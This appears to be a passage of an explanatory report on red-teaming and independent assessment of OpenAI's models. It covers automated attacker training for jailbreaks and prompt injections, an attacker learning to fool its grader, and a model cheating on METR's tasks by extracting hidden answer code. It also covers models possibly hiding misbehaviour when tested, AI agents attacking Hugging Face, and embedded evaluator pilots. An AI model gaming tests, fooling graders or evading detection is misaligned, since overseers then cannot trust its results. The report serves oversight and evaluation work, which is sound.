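Novelty is one minus the attack's similarity to the most similar earlier attempt. To measure similarity, the researchers convert each attack into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, remove the part associated with the goal, and compare what remains, which mostly reflects style. Brevity matters because otherwise the attacker could make an old attack look new by adding irrelevant text. The first attempt has no earlier ones to be compared with, so the attacker is instead rewarded for staying close to a sample attack.

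The terms are multiplied so that the attacker can't ignore any of them. Suppose a near-copy scores 0.95 for success but only 0.05 for novelty, while another attack scores 0.5 and 0.4. The near-copy would score higher if the terms were added (1.0 to 0.9), but it scores lower when they are multiplied (about 0.05 to 0.2, leaving out brevity and some rescaling).

Beutel and colleagues tested the method on GPT-4 Turbo. These are the average results for jailbreaks:

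| Method | Successful attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the attacker one example, with no further training | 1% | 0.67 |
| Training for success alone | 96% | 0.05 |
| An earlier method that also rewards novelty | 69% | 0.21 |
| Beutel and colleagues' full method | 79% | 0.48 |

The full method succeeds somewhat less often but produces far more varied attacks, although its success rate varied considerably between training runs. A more serious problem is that an attack counted as successful if OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the reply as unsafe. When the researchers checked whether attacks achieved their assigned goals, the multi-step methods succeeded only 3% of the time. The attacker had mostly learned to get any unsafe reply it could. It may also learn to fool the grader instead of the target model, which Beutel and colleagues call an open problem.

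The method worked more as intended on prompt injections, where only the goal-specific question measured success. The full method succeeded 35% of the time on these, compared with 2% for an attacker without the extra training.

By 2026, automated attackers had a central role in OpenAI's testing. Attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the prompts for the fixed jailbreak tests in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The prompts were designed to defeat earlier GPT models, so a newer model's better score partly reflects how OpenAI chose the test. The company took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training, to check whether Astra had only learned to resist familiar attacks. It also ran tests in which other attackers could adapt over several turns, and counted a series of attempts as a failure for the model if any attempt succeeded.

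Automation helps least with the need for expertise, because someone still has to know whether the answers are dangerous, or whether the model grading them is accurate.

### Criticism of the method itself

Feffer and colleagues doubt that "red teaming" is defined clearly enough for companies and governments to rely on it as much as they do. In the cases and research they reviewed, people used the term for activities with different aims, testers and standards of success. Testers with little time also tended to return to areas where harmful replies were easy to get, leaving harder risks unexplored. They argue that treating red teaming as an answer to every risk verges on "security theater," which reassures people without protecting them much.

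They don't want companies to stop red teaming. In every case they studied, it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They propose a list of questions to settle beforehand and report on afterwards, including how much risk is acceptable, how to measure success and who is responsible for fixing faults.

Ahmad and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They cite Feffer's paper when they say that red teaming is not a panacea, and they thank him for his advice. In the white paper, they address many of his team's questions about testers, access and instructions, but they don't set an acceptable level of risk or say who must act on a finding.

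Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, object that AI companies test too narrowly and too late. Military red teams questioned a plan's assumptions before anyone acted on it, whereas AI red teams mostly look for flaws in a model that already exists. Majumdar and colleagues want red teaming to cover seven stages, from the first idea for a system to its retirement. At the first stage, a team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all. They also say testing is "performative" unless an organisation tracks each finding, fixes the important ones and checks that the fixes haven't caused new problems.

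OpenAI met much of that last demand when it handled the GPT-4o voice problem, since it built a mitigation, measured it and reported a side effect. The white paper also covers testing whole products, with their filters and tools, as well as models. But the campaigns it describes start only once there is something to test. Majumdar and colleagues admit that their broader approach would be hard to coordinate, and that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer well to AI.

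The sycophantic update supports their case for starting earlier. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that it had probably contributed to the sycophancy. A red team reviewing the training plan could have asked what the model would learn from being rewarded for pleasing users.

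## How independent of OpenAI are the outside testers?

Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts reduce "real or perceived conflicts of interest" in judging a model's risks. An employee who reports a serious fault may hold up a launch that colleagues have worked on for months, and may own shares in the company. An outside tester usually has neither problem, but can depend on OpenAI for paid work, access to unreleased models, or permission to publish.

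The testers' independence depends on who selects them, who pays them, who sets the scope and access, who may publish, and who acts on the results. These arrangements differ between individual red teamers and third-party assessors, and most of the terms OpenAI has published apply to the assessors.

### Individual red teamers

OpenAI makes nearly all the decisions about its Red Teaming Network. It selects, pays and instructs the testers, and its staff judge what they find. Members can still publish their own research, but OpenAI warned applicants that red teaming projects often come with non-disclosure agreements or "remain confidential for an indefinite period".

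As a result, the public mostly learns what red teamers found from OpenAI's own system cards and blog posts. A tester who thought OpenAI had played down a serious finding in a system card could complain to the company, but might not be free to say so in public. Testers of GPT-4, who worked before the network existed, did however describe their experiences to the Financial Times in 2023.

OpenAI also told applicants that it would emphasise new perspectives in later campaigns, so members can't count on a second invitation. This brings in more people, but gives anyone who wants more work a reason to stay on good terms with the company. That incentive is a weakness in the arrangement, though it isn't evidence that any tester has softened a finding.

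### What third-party assessors sign

OpenAI named some of its assessors in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025). They were two government bodies, the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, and three private organisations: METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. The assessors tested early checkpoints of o3 and the final launch candidates.

In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with assessors. Under one clause, assessors may use their results for research or academic publication only if the use is non-commercial, reveals no confidential information without permission, and has OpenAI's written approval in advance. Confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, anything the assessor discovers by using them, and the terms of the contract.

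The definition of an unreleased model covers individual snapshots. So if an assessor found a fault in an early snapshot that OpenAI never released, the finding could stay confidential even after the finished model went on sale.

Another, looser excerpt exempts non-commercial research on publicly available versions from confidentiality. Most of its restrictions end two years after OpenAI shares the information, but trade secrets stay protected. OpenAI calls the excerpts illustrative, so an assessor's terms may differ.

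OpenAI defends these terms by saying that confidentiality agreements let it share sensitive material that assessors need. It says it reviews their drafts to protect that material and check facts, and it points to reports on its models that METR, Apollo Research and Irregular published after such a review. It offers to pay assessors because they need stable funding, though some decline, and it never makes payment depend on the result.

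A factual check is useful, since an outsider can easily misunderstand how a company set up a model. But the published clause requires OpenAI's approval without limiting its reasons for refusing, so assessors have to trust the company to refuse only over confidentiality or accuracy. The promise about payment also leaves a gap, because an assessor can be sure of its fee for a harsh report and still worry about getting the next contract.

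OpenAI describes outside assessment as an extra layer "alongside our internal work" that protects against self-confirmation. On this view, assessors supply evidence and OpenAI decides what to do with it. This works well enough for catching honest mistakes. But if OpenAI and an assessor disagreed about whether a model was safe to release, OpenAI would decide, and it might also control how much the public learned about the disagreement.

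### METR's evaluations

METR is a nonprofit that grew out of the Alignment Research Center team that examined GPT-4. It takes no payment for evaluating OpenAI's models, so it is a good test of whether money is the main obstacle to independence. OpenAI's communications and legal teams still had to approve its reports on GPT-5 (August 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) before publication, as METR disclosed in both. A METR staff member said the redactions to the GPT-5 report did not alter its conclusions.

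According to the note on the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would check for confidential material and intellectual property, not approve conclusions about risk. METR changed neither its conclusions nor its tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight", although it also called it an excellent step forward.

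This is good evidence that OpenAI did not use its power to change METR's findings about these two models. It is weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a report that could stop a launch, because neither of these reports could have done so. The evidence is also selective, since readers only hear about reviews that ended in publication.

METR's results show another kind of dependence. It tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

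| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores. OpenAI had supplied those scores, so METR relied partly on the developer's own figures to answer one of the most important questions in the evaluation.

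OpenAI had also told METR about incidents in which the model misbehaved during internal use. METR found this reassuring, since a company that catches and reports small problems would probably catch larger ones. But METR added that if a future model showed fewer problems, it might have learned to avoid detection. Finding out whether it has requires deep access to the company's internal systems, so an evaluator can't do it by testing the model shortly before release.

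### Proposed remedies

Pooled funding would weaken the link between assessors and the companies they assess. Developers would pay into a common fund, and somebody else would choose and pay the assessors. This would help organisations that rely on OpenAI's fees, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from reviewing METR's reports, which it could do because it had shared confidential information.

Published standards deal more directly with access and publication. One of them, the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1, sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. It also requires evaluators to publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find, according to the *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce gives developers advance notice of serious security flaws that have a feasible fix. It puts most problems with a model's behaviour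 in a separate category, so a developer can't keep every unwelcome finding secret on security grounds.

In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest is a time-limited audit of a particular system, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Readers could use a scale like this to judge how much confidence to place in an assessment, whereas the phrase "independently tested" can cover anything from a few days with a finished model to months inside the company.

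Assessors can also tell readers about what a developer made them leave out. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, none of the companies' redactions removed anything important to its conclusions. This tells readers whether the missing passages would have changed those conclusions, though they still have to trust METR's judgment.

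### From final snapshots to embedded assessors

Pressure for deeper access grew after OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with an employee's access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar "employee-like access".

Ten days later, OpenAI published a document by Ahmad, the white paper's lead author, on what it wanted assessors to examine. It centres on safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, assessors would check whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions in the safety case, and whether training rewards a model for deception. Developers would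 get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Assessors were to challenge OpenAI's assumptions and reach their own conclusions, but OpenAI wrote the list of subjects.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models scheme against their developers, published its own case for deeper access on 29 September 2026. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argues that testing a model's final snapshot could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause serious harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which an outsider can't examine by sending prompts to a model. A model may also behave differently if it recognises it is being tested.

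Apollo Research therefore wants outsiders to assess whole training runs, including intermediate checkpoints, training data, reward signals, and how the developer responded to warning signs. It intends to do this work itself, so it has a stake in the argument. But METR had already reached much the same view about the limits of testing before release, and the access levels in the 2024 white paper cover only versions of a model, not how the company uses it.

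*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, recommends doing this kind of work continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear route for raising disputes. Assessors would cover the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the models' alignment.

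### The November pilot

On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced a pilot with four organisations. The plans differ considerably, according to the organisations' announcements and the passages quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
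| Goodfire | How models work internally, to help monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within the chosen run; a separate assessment of monitoring is planned |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks on site from early December |

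Goodfire's role is the hardest to call independent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares it to contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down, which at least suggests that Goodfire values its separation from OpenAI.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The staff will see at least one internal-only model, its raw chain of thought, selected evaluations and records of earlier tests. They can request more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce will publish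 what it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions.

Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, which is a substantial restriction because Apollo argues for embedded assessment partly because of what such models might do before the public sees them. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes to the committee, but the published terms don't give it the power to stop a training run or a release.

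Apollo's redaction terms are similar. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the organisation's right to explain the limits of its work in public as an essential part of the agreement.

The rules on talking to staff are tighter. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, though it may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The publication rule protects readers from rumors presented as fact. But an employee with a complaint about management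 might well keep quiet if management had to know about the conversation.

### Critics and replies

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. She told NPR that interviews matter because staff can point out what an outsider has missed (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She also noted that no assessor could see what employees were telling each other on the company's internal Slack.

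Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. By early October, OpenAI had fired him and two other safety employees, and the three later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. He may have a grievance over being fired, but he knew from experience what outside investigators needed. Transluce, which had no such grievance, had already written that its access was not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access.

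Ahmad replied that the assessors were getting "deep access" to highly sensitive models and tools that OpenAI's own researchers use, chosen for their importance to the safety claims being assessed. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen these relationships. OpenAI added that assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list and request official statements about things they had learned informally.

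These replies defend the pilot as a first step, but they don't show that it meets Altman's promise. Ordinary employees don't usually need clearance for each colleague they talk to. Raila's point about standards is fair, since AEF-1 covers independent evaluations in general and GovAI had only published recommendations, but OpenAI could have adopted more of those recommendations. A pilot of six weeks or four months falls far short of continuous assessment, although Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow theirs with a broader one in early 2027.

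Mowshowitz welcomed the pilot and considered its partners credible, but concluded that it fell short of Altman's September pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, which Mowshowitz thought plausible. The accord and the pledge are separate commitments, so OpenAI could meet one without meeting the other.

By early December, Apollo was also complaining about its access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive result. Apollo still plans to publish its reports, including a list of the questions it could not assess.
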